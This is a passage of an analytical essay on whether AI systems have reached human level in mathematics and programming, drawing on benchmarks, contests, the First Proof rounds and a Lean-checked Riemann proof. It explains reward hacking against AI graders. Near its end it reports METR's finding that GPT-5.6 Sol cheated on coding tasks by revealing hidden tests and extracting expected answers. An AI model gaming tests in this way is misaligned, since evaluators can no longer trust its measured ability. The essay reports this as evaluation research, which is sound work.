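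P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × log₂(t ÷ h)))

Here β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a 100-minute horizon and METR's typical β of 0.6, a model completes about 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, programming and science questions | 50–200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
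| Using websites and desktop software | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No useful horizon, because longer videos were hardly harder | None |

A horizon 40–100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about two years, which matches METR's estimate.

The figures are rough because METR mostly used published scores and, for several benchmarks, had to estimate how long people would take. For one set of contest problems, a METR researcher timed himself. Some of the horizons are also longer than any task in the benchmark they come from.

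Computer use is the most informative row, because it involves no physical work and its benchmarks are easy to score. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* reports that on one of these benchmarks, OSWorld, people succeeded on about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best systems in 2025 scored a little over 40%. So AI performance on a digital task could still lag well behind its performance in mathematics, even when the results are easy to check. Poor mouse control explained many of the failures on OSWorld, but models also did badly on WebArena, where they could read web pages as code.

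The comparison can't rule out the measurement effect, because everything in it except self-driving is a benchmark. METR acknowledges that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so reinforcement learning can easily improve performance on them. It also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks mostly leave out the main skills of both. METR does not seem to have published a newer comparison of this kind. In September 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still predicted that horizons for economically valuable tasks would differ by several orders of magnitude.

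### Games, forecasting and persuasion

AI has also matched or beaten experts outside mathematics and programming. Games are the oldest example, and Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi through reinforcement learning. Games were the first case if any activity counts, and they fit the argument better than anything else because the rules determine who has won and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Mathematics and programming can still be the first broad fields of professional work where AI reaches human level.

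Forecasting is more surprising. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, in which hundreds of entrants predict real events. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. Nobody knew the answers when entrants made their forecasts, so no system could have memorised the answers.

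One tournament is weak evidence of a general lead, since several AI companies entered and the luckiest of many systems will look better than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, explains that parity here meant the two were statistically indistinguishable, which does not mean they were equally good.

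These results support the argument about checking. A question about an election eventually gets a clear answer, but developers don't have to wait for it. They can give a system only the information available before a past event and ask it to forecast the outcome. They can then change its instructions and run the same question again. This gives them the kind of practice Karpathy describes, which is repeatable, takes few resources and is scored automatically.

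Performance also seems to drop where outcomes are harder to check. For example, a conditional forecast might give the probability of a stock market crash if a certain party wins the next election. If the party loses, nobody learns whether the forecast was good. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier. Experts thought the systems were still worse than the best human forecasters, though a new benchmark was not yet ready.

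Persuasion is the hardest case for the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and rated the position again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

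| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

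The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

Persuasion has a measurable outcome, but it meets few of Wei's conditions, since a typical conversation took 14 minutes and one person's change of opinion is weak evidence of the argument's quality. The researchers told general models to rely on information but did not train them on the task. AI can therefore reach expert performance without a quick, automatic reward for that task, though earlier training on human preferences may have helped. The result also strengthens the case for a measurement effect,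 because when researchers ran a careful test in a field without an automatic check, AI was ahead there too.

### The parts that no program can check

Automatic checks cover only part of each field. Lean can't show whether a theorem is interesting, and software tests can't show whether the customer asked for the wrong thing. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematicians keep adding new ones. They also acknowledge that mathematical taste is still an open problem for AI. A system could therefore become superhuman at the checkable part and remain well below human level in the field as a whole.

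One reply is that developers can also train on graded rubrics, which are lists of criteria that experts write for a task. A rubric for explaining a proof might give one point for stating the main idea first, one for defining every symbol, and two for an example that shows why a condition is necessary. An AI grader awards the points, and the total becomes the reward. This lets a computer apply expert judgment millions of times.

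The weakness is the grader, because a model in training will learn whatever raises its score. If the grader gives points for any example, the model may add one to every explanation, even where it confuses the reader. This is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek avoided AI graders for reasoning tasks because of it. It did train a grader for general helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers, but used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. A detailed rubric may be harder to exploit than a general judgment of helpfulness, but it has the same basic problem.

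Skill could also transfer from checkable tasks to other tasks without any rubric. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had practised only mathematics, coding and logic, also did well on graduate-level questions with definite answers in biology, physics and chemistry. It remained limited at writing and at answering open-ended questions, so DeepSeek added other data and further training to produce the final model.

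The 2026 results in forecasting and persuasion suggest that general models have become much broader since then. They don't show that practice in mathematics caused this, because developers also trained those models on many other things. When an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in November, the newsletter Understanding AI said that such ability might extend little beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding.

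A controlled experiment could settle part of this question. Developers would take two copies of the same model, give one extra training on formal proofs, and ask both to propose conjectures in a branch of mathematics. Mathematicians would then judge the conjectures without knowing which copy produced them.

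## Applying the criteria to mathematics

By December 2026, AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved almost every problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath, and helped a mathematician prove the Riemann Hypothesis. To conclude that AI is human-level in mathematics, we would need a domain, a reference group, a source of new tasks, stated conditions, a way to score the answers and a decision rule. The evidence includes a good comparison with people on the easiest of these tasks, but none on the hardest.

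### Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's strongest secondary-school students six problems, each worth seven points. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned an officially certified score of 35 out of 42 in July 2025. An experimental OpenAI model reached the same score within the contest's time limits, but former medallists, not the IMO, graded its proofs. Companies have claimed perfect scores for 2026, though I know of no official confirmation.

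For a narrow claim about competition problems, the DeepMind result satisfies nearly all six parts. The reference group is the contestants, who attempted the same new problems, and official graders marked the work. The threshold for a gold medal, which roughly the top tenth of contestants reach, came from the contestants' scores, not from the company. The conditions are less satisfactory, because a time limit does not stop a system from making many attempts in parallel. The sample is also tiny, and five successes out of six are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 44% to 97%.

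I think this is enough to call AI human-level at Olympiad problems. It is only weak evidence of AI's ability to do research, where a problem may have no solution, or none that can be worked out in an afternoon.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems left after Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's errors. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Because of the corrections, the two percentages come from different versions of the test, so part of the rise does not reflect better models.

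Tier 4 has new tasks, stated conditions and automatic scoring. It covers only problems whose answers a program can check, so a system can pass without proving anything. It has no decision rule, and it has no measured reference group because the human teams in Epoch AI's competition worked on a separate set of 23 problems. I guess that any single mathematician would score far below 97.6%, because the problems come from many specialities, but nobody has tested this.

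### Research questions with unpublished answers

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof in February 2026 to test AI on the kind of question that mathematicians meet in their own work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten such questions. The group had already proved each answer in about five pages or less but had never posted the proofs or presented them in a talk. Anyone could try the questions until the group released its answers on 13 February.

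The results of that first round are hard to interpret. The organisers tried public models, which confidently offered proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI entered a model still in training and said that at least five of its proofs, later six, were probably correct. Liu puts the number at about five, and at six for Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind. But OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts. The mathematician Daniel Litt estimated that all the models together had solved perhaps eight. He added in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that they had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

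For the June round the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and wrote down in advance how hard they thought each problem was. A referee checked each proof.
2. The authors tried their problems on several public models, through a service that kept no data. The models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The organisers dropped two others because the models had found results in the literature that nearly answered them.
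3. Each of four AI systems received all ten problems and had 24 hours to solve them without human help.
4. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each. A solution with an error could still pass if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without a further review.

Between them, the systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness that academics at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built mainly around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Howlett scores it at six or seven, because some solutions were borderline, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone at four or five. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186, compared with $117 for ChatGPT alone.

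Two of the problems show how much judgment such a score involves. The first starts with a set of weights that add up to one. Each weight gets a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the weights whose coins land heads are added up. For which p is this total at least p, with probability at least p? The authors had proved that the inequality holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed that connection. It proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that seems to be new, and it found counterexamples for every other p between 1/3 and 1. Neither ProofCouncil nor the authors had answered the question completely, and all three referees recommended only minor revisions to ProofCouncil's solution.

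Richard Schwartz wrote the second problem as a variant of a theorem he had already published about paper Möbius bands. Three systems passed by adapting his proof without properly crediting him, and two of them reused the labels from his paper. The problem was unpublished, but a close variant of its solution was in print, so it does not meet a strict definition of a novel task.

The third round was in October. Proofs could now be up to 12 pages long, and referees graded correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer scored lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* gives the scores, counting a solution as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models.

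| System | Main models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (no answer to five) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) also notes that the first three systems in the table could search the web. MerLean did worse than Astra alone although it used the same model, so a more elaborate harness does not always help. First Proof (2026) announced that each of the ten problems had been solved by at least one system, and that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more than in June. Ten problems are too few to measure such progress. A system with a constant 80% success rate would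 solve nine or more of ten problems 38% of the time, and seven or fewer 32% of the time. Still, the underlying model was newer, and Astra's run cost only $36, so I suspect most of the improvement is real.

### The specialists who did not take the test

First Proof is very strong on task source, conditions and scoring. Nature described the June round as the first test to combine research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians. The organisers also state clearly that the domain covers only proofs of statements chosen by someone else. But they did not measure a reference group or set a score at which a system would count as human-level.

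Newspapers compared the models with humans even though no people had taken the test. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* concluded in June that no model had matched a top human mathematician. The organisers had accepted only problems that their authors had already solved, so the authors' 100% on the ten problems was certain from the start.

Five groups of authors in the June round reported how long they had worked on their proofs, which provides a rough substitute for a human baseline. One group needed a few hours, another several days, a third about 27 hours spread over two weeks (assuming a 40-hour week), a fourth four to five weeks, and a fifth four to five months. Only the first would clearly have finished within the 24 hours that the systems had, so ProofCouncil would probably beat most specialists under an equal time limit. However, the groups had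 a harder task in one respect, because they did not know in advance that a short proof existed, while anyone taking the test could assume that it did.

The time humans spent on a problem was also a poor guide to how difficult it was for the systems. No system made substantial progress on the 27-hour problem, which is about maps between four-dimensional boxes, but one system solved the problem that had taken four to five weeks, with an approach that the authors had not thought of and that impressed the referees. A system that matches specialists overall may therefore still fail on problems that those specialists find fairly manageable.

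A proper baseline is affordable. Suppose that three other specialists attempted each of the ten problems for two working weeks, at $100 an hour:

10 × 3 × 80 × $100 = $240,000

With only ten problems, the result would still be imprecise, but it would be the first measurement of how mathematicians do on the same research questions given to an AI system.

### Open problems and the number of attempts

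Nobody can measure a human baseline on problems that no human has solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that pass rates, accepted proofs and resolved problems are not directly comparable. A count of solved problems is much more informative if the developer also publishes how many problems the system tried.

| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
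|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia on Erdős problems | 700 | 4 without human help | 0.6% |
| Epoch AI's Erdős set, within a fixed budget | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results claimed | About 9%, if each group answers one problem |

The rows involve different systems and problems, so they do not form a trend. But all the systems fail on the great majority of open problems, as any mathematician does. Epoch AI's set covers more parts of a claim than the others, because it fixes the problems and budget in advance and uses Lean to score the proofs.

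OpenAI's manuscripts are harder to assess. Liu counts 722 of them, and Understanding AI reports 706 results. About half had not been verified when OpenAI released them on 6 October. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify, a checking agent that Liu presents as one of his group's systems, found mistakes in all eleven manuscripts the group reports on. A mistake can be anything from a slip to a fatal gap, so the theorems may still be true. Liu thinks that if many of them hold up, they would be milestones in their areas.

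Another difficulty is that "AI solved Navier–Stokes" can refer to different theorems, and its value as evidence depends on which one is meant. In September, OpenAI's agents produced a proof that a fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on it. Liu says that this is not the unforced Millennium Prize Problem, while Understanding AI describes it as a solution to a Millennium problem. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case without a force. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had checked it independently, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical part.

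### The Riemann Hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Some zeros lie at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis states that all the others have real part 1/2. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper.

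A day later, two organisations certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of formal mathematics. Several checks supported the certificate:

- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.
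- All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used no additional unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).
- Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted the proof. So did several other checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect one.
- The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Mint (2026) describes this check and the one before it.

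Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in different programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors. I have little doubt that the theorem is true.

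Alpöge contributed substantially to the work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That argument relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it supplied. The only evidence for this division of labour is his own description of about six weeks of joint work.

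Mathematicians now have to understand the proof. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that reading a paper normally gives him a deep understanding of why a result is true, and that the computer check has not. A team at Anthropic has shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the first readable guides are appearing. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize.

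### Why a solved problem is not a baseline comparison

The Riemann proof is the most impressive item in this evidence, but it meets the fewest requirements for a human-level claim. Its scoring is excellent and the task was certainly new, but its domain is a single theorem. Anthropic has not published a list of the other famous problems that people tried and failed to solve with Claude. The list matters because a company that tries 200 famous problems, with a 1% chance of solving each, has an 87% chance of solving at least one. The public would then hear about the historic proof but not that the system fails 99% of the time.

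The choice of problem also affects the result. Alpöge could pick a problem that suited Claude and his own expertise, and he could change direction whenever an approach failed. In an ordinary test, the testers choose the problems and the system works alone. Because Alpöge and Claude worked together, the natural comparison would be with similar mathematicians who had the same six weeks but no AI. Very few people could serve as controls, and fewer still would agree to spend six weeks on a problem they expected not to solve.

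One could reply that controls are unnecessary, because no sample of experts would have solved it either. Mathematicians had tried and failed for 167 years, and proving such a theorem seems a higher standard than the average score of thirty professors. I accept this reply for the limited claim that Alpöge and Claude together did something the field had not managed. Neither luck nor memorised answers can explain a correct proof of that length.

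The reply does not establish that Claude is human-level in mathematics, since Claude could have an extraordinary success on one problem and still fail on ordinary ones. Anthropic's Siege solved only three of the ten First Proof problems in October, though it used a different version of Claude, worked without a mathematician and declined to answer five. The 167 years are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the people who failed lacked the necessary tools. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the proof as containing practically all the number theory of the past 50 years.

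A human may even have solved the problem. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. According to Understanding AI, Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it. If the proof is correct, the claim that no expert could have solved the problem is false.

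### A correct proof of the wrong statement

One small omission can make a formal statement much weaker than the intended theorem. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number n there are two primes, p and p + 2, that are both larger than n. If the formal statement leaves out "larger than n", a single pair, such as 3 and 5, is enough to prove it. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the conjecture would remain open.

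The Riemann proof is fairly safe from this error because mathematicians had already written and examined Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Other results have no such previously examined statement. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released Lean-checked proofs that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that a fairly short series of additions and multiplications can compute, and VNP is a wider class. Leslie Valiant conjectured this difference in 1979 as an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem in computer science. Anthropic admitted in its paper that the match between its formal statements and the intended claims "was judged only by AI readers", according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

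AI readers may share the misunderstanding of the AI that wrote the formal statement, so their agreement is weak evidence that the statement is correct. Critics of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof have questioned whether its formal statement captures the informal one. Researchers have begun to study this kind of review, for example with the benchmark *LeanReviewBench* (2026). In a test of human-level performance, specialists should approve every formal statement before the system starts, because people may be tempted to overlook a flaw in a statement after somebody announces a historic proof of it.

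### Posing, checking and explaining

Demis Hassabis made a more basic objection at Davos in January 2026, which Marcus (2026) reproduces from a transcript in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is "much harder" than solving one, and that current systems were nowhere near doing it, however many Erdős problems they solved. The Riemann proof ten months later does not meet this objection, because Riemann posed the question and a person chose the approach.

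Hassabis was describing AGI, which he thinks must include the highest levels of human creativity. That standard is too high for a claim about ordinary research mathematicians, hardly any of whom will pose a conjecture as fruitful as Riemann's. But they do choose their own problems, make modest conjectures and invent definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this work at least as important as proving theorems, and say they have no concrete proposal for measuring it. We therefore don't know whether AI is above or below human level at this work.

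There is more evidence about checking proofs, but it consists of selected cases. Liu reports that OSVerify found an error in a number-theory paper after three other AI tools had searched for twelve rounds without finding one. Nobody gave the same paper to human referees, and a fair test would also need to count false alarms on correct papers.

AI systems seem to be weaker at explaining than at any other mathematical activity that has been graded. In June, First Proof's referees complained that the systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, and only four of Astra's ten had adequate citations. But the referees judged ChatGPT's solution to one June problem perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one. They did not grade the authors' solutions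 on the same scale, so even this comparison with people is informal.

### The verdict

*Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from August 2026, makes the deliberately weak conjecture that some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate. The evidence now easily supports this. A claim of human-level performance has to replace each "some" with a definite value, and so far only claims about the Olympiad come close to doing that.

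I think the best systems would already outscore most individual mathematicians on short research proofs from many fields. If specialists attempted First Proof's problems and most scored lower than these systems, that would justify calling AI human-level at proving given statements, but not at mathematics as a whole, because choosing questions and building theory are a large part of the field and nobody has tested them.

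| Activity | Best evidence by December 2026 | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 35 of 42 points, officially graded | More problems | Human-level |
| Hard problems with exact answers | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Human scores | Probably above any individual, but unmeasured |
| Proving or refuting given statements | 9 of 10 in First Proof's October round | Specialists' scores and a decision rule | Probably human-level for short proofs, but not established |
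| Checking proofs | Errors found in selected papers | Human referees on the same papers, and a count of false alarms | Unknown |
| Explaining | Weak exposition scores in First Proof | Human solutions graded on the same scale | Probably below professional standard |
| Finding conjectures | No systematic test | An agreed way to measure it | Unknown |
| Building theory | No systematic test | An agreed way to measure it | Unknown |
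| **Mathematics as a whole** | **Strong results on given problems** | **Coverage of the other activities** | **Not established** |

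## Applying the criteria to programming

By the end of 2026, AI systems were beating some of the world's best programmers on the same contest problems. These problems are short, and a program can mark the answers. Most programmers spend their time changing code that other people wrote or building systems over weeks, and there is much less evidence about how AI systems perform on that work. The table applies the six parts of a testable claim to each kind of work.

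| Part | Contest problems | Repairs to existing code | Engineering over days or weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Short, self-contained problems | Fixing a described fault in a real project | Building or changing a large system, including deciding what it should do |
| Reference group | The contestants | Developers who maintain such projects | Professional developers or teams |
| Task source | New problems for every contest | Mostly public projects, which models may have seen | Few suitable tasks |
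| Conditions | Same time limit, but very different computing | One attempt for the model, review and revision for people | Rarely the same for both sides |
| Scoring | Hidden tests | Hidden tests, which can pass code that maintainers reject | No agreed method |
| Decision rule | A ranking or medal threshold | None | None |

### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three university students five hours and one shared computer. The 2025 World Finals had 12 problems, and a team got credit for a problem only if its program passed every hidden test. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and the best human team solved 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), the system had the same problem sheet and time limit as the human teams, and an official judge evaluated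 its programs.

A lead of one problem in 12 is weak evidence that OpenAI's system was better than the best team. The students also had to take turns at one keyboard, while OpenAI used several models. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model needed nine submissions for the last one. There has been no rematch, because ICPC moved the 2026 finals to April 2027.

The Japanese contest site AtCoder provides a clearer comparison over time. Its annual World Tour Finals bring a dozen of the strongest competitive programmers to Tokyo. In the heuristic division, they write programs for an open-ended problem, such as planning a factory's production, and the best score wins because no perfect answer is expected. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI model by about 9.5% after ten hours (*Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?*, Government Technology,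 2025). OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions.

In 2026 an OpenAI model won both divisions of a world coding competition. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the model's score. In the algorithm division, the model solved all five problems in seven hours, including problems C and E, which no human solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300.

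The test conditions were good, but not equal for the system and the human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system had no internet access and used a small harness to apply more computing to each problem. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, does not seem to have published the cost. The heuristic contest ran over two days. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) bars submissions overnight, but a system that kept computing would still gain the hours that people need for sleep. The final ranking used inputs that contestants had not seen during the contest, so nobody could win by tuning a program to the provisional inputs.

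### The informatics Olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the equivalent contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can earn partial marks with a program that handles only the easier cases, and they may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Nearly 400 students took part in August 2026, and Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

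A system from the chipmaker Nvidia scored 535.4 on the same problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) say they ran it before the problems became public, with the contestants' time limit, submission limit and internet restrictions. But the IOI did not supervise the run, so readers have to trust that Nvidia followed those rules. The system's lead over Xu was 37 points, about a third of the points for one problem, and it came from one contest.

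The method shows how far a contest score depends on search. In its general form it has five rounds for each problem:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs.
2. The software groups similar programs together and picks ten that differ as much as possible.
3. It submits those ten and receives their scores on each part of the problem.
4. The model uses these scores and three earlier programs to write the next batch.

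On the 2025 problems, a general version of Nvidia's larger model scored 304 points with a single attempt at each problem. After five rounds it scored 502, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. Like the model, human contestants may submit 50 programs and see their scores. But the model could write a thousand programs for one problem and discard 950 of them, which no student can do.

The best models no longer need this help. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reports October tests by an independent evaluation company, in which GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved all 18 problems from the last three Olympiads. The models could run their own tests, but they had no internet access and received no information about their scores until they had finished. Astra cost an average of $6.50 per problem.

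Most other models did worse on newer problems. The average score across 40 models was 60.8% for 2024, 56.4% for 2025 and 52.9% for 2026. Claude Opus 5 fell from 100% to 87.2% and then to 65.8%. Contamination could explain the decline, since the 2026 contest took place after the models' training. However, the gold threshold for people also fell, from 438.3 points in 2025 to 361.1 in 2026, so the latest problems were probably harder for everyone. Neither explanation matters much for Astra and Gemini, which got full marks on all three sets.

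One victory can still exaggerate a strong system's usual level. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) also reports that the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and that its overall rating would place it 66th among active users.

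Systems from several companies have outscored the best people in different programming contests, on new problems, with automatic scoring and human scores for comparison. AI is therefore above human level at contest programming as a whole, even compared with the world's best competitors. However, a contest problem states exactly what the program must do, and nobody has to maintain the program afterwards.

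### The length of a task as a threshold

METR's time horizon, already used to compare fields, is an attempt to measure more of a programmer's job. As a threshold, it is based on the length of the tasks a system can do rather than the system's rank among people. METR measures how long skilled people take on each task, runs the AI system on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve of the system's success rate against task length. The 50% and 80% horizons that METR reports are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

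A system with a ten-hour horizon may need only twenty minutes for a task that takes people ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing the horizon with how long the system can run.

The choice of success rate changes the result greatly. Turning METR's formula for the curve around, with h again as the 50% horizon and β as the steepness, gives the task length at which the system succeeds with probability q:

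t = h × 2^(−ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ β)

With a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours and METR's typical β of 0.6, this gives:

| Success rate | Task length for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.3 hours |
| 80% | 2.3 hours |
| 95% | 23 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve further than the data justify, but they show how a system can complete half of all day-long tasks and still need supervision on short ones. An employer who can easily check the results might be content with the 50% horizon, while one who can't would care far more about the 95% row.

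A time horizon leaves out how often people fail, so it is not yet a comparison with them. If 60% of experienced developers can finish an 11-hour task within two working days, a system that succeeds half the time is slightly worse than they are. If only 30% can finish, it is considerably better. The length of a task also depends on who does it, since a developer who knows the code may need an hour for a change that takes a newcomer all day. METR has measured human times for only a few of its longest tasks and has estimated the rest.

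The estimates also change when the tasks are different. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The upward trend is therefore much more certain than any single model's figure.

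### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating runs (METR, 2026).

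| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

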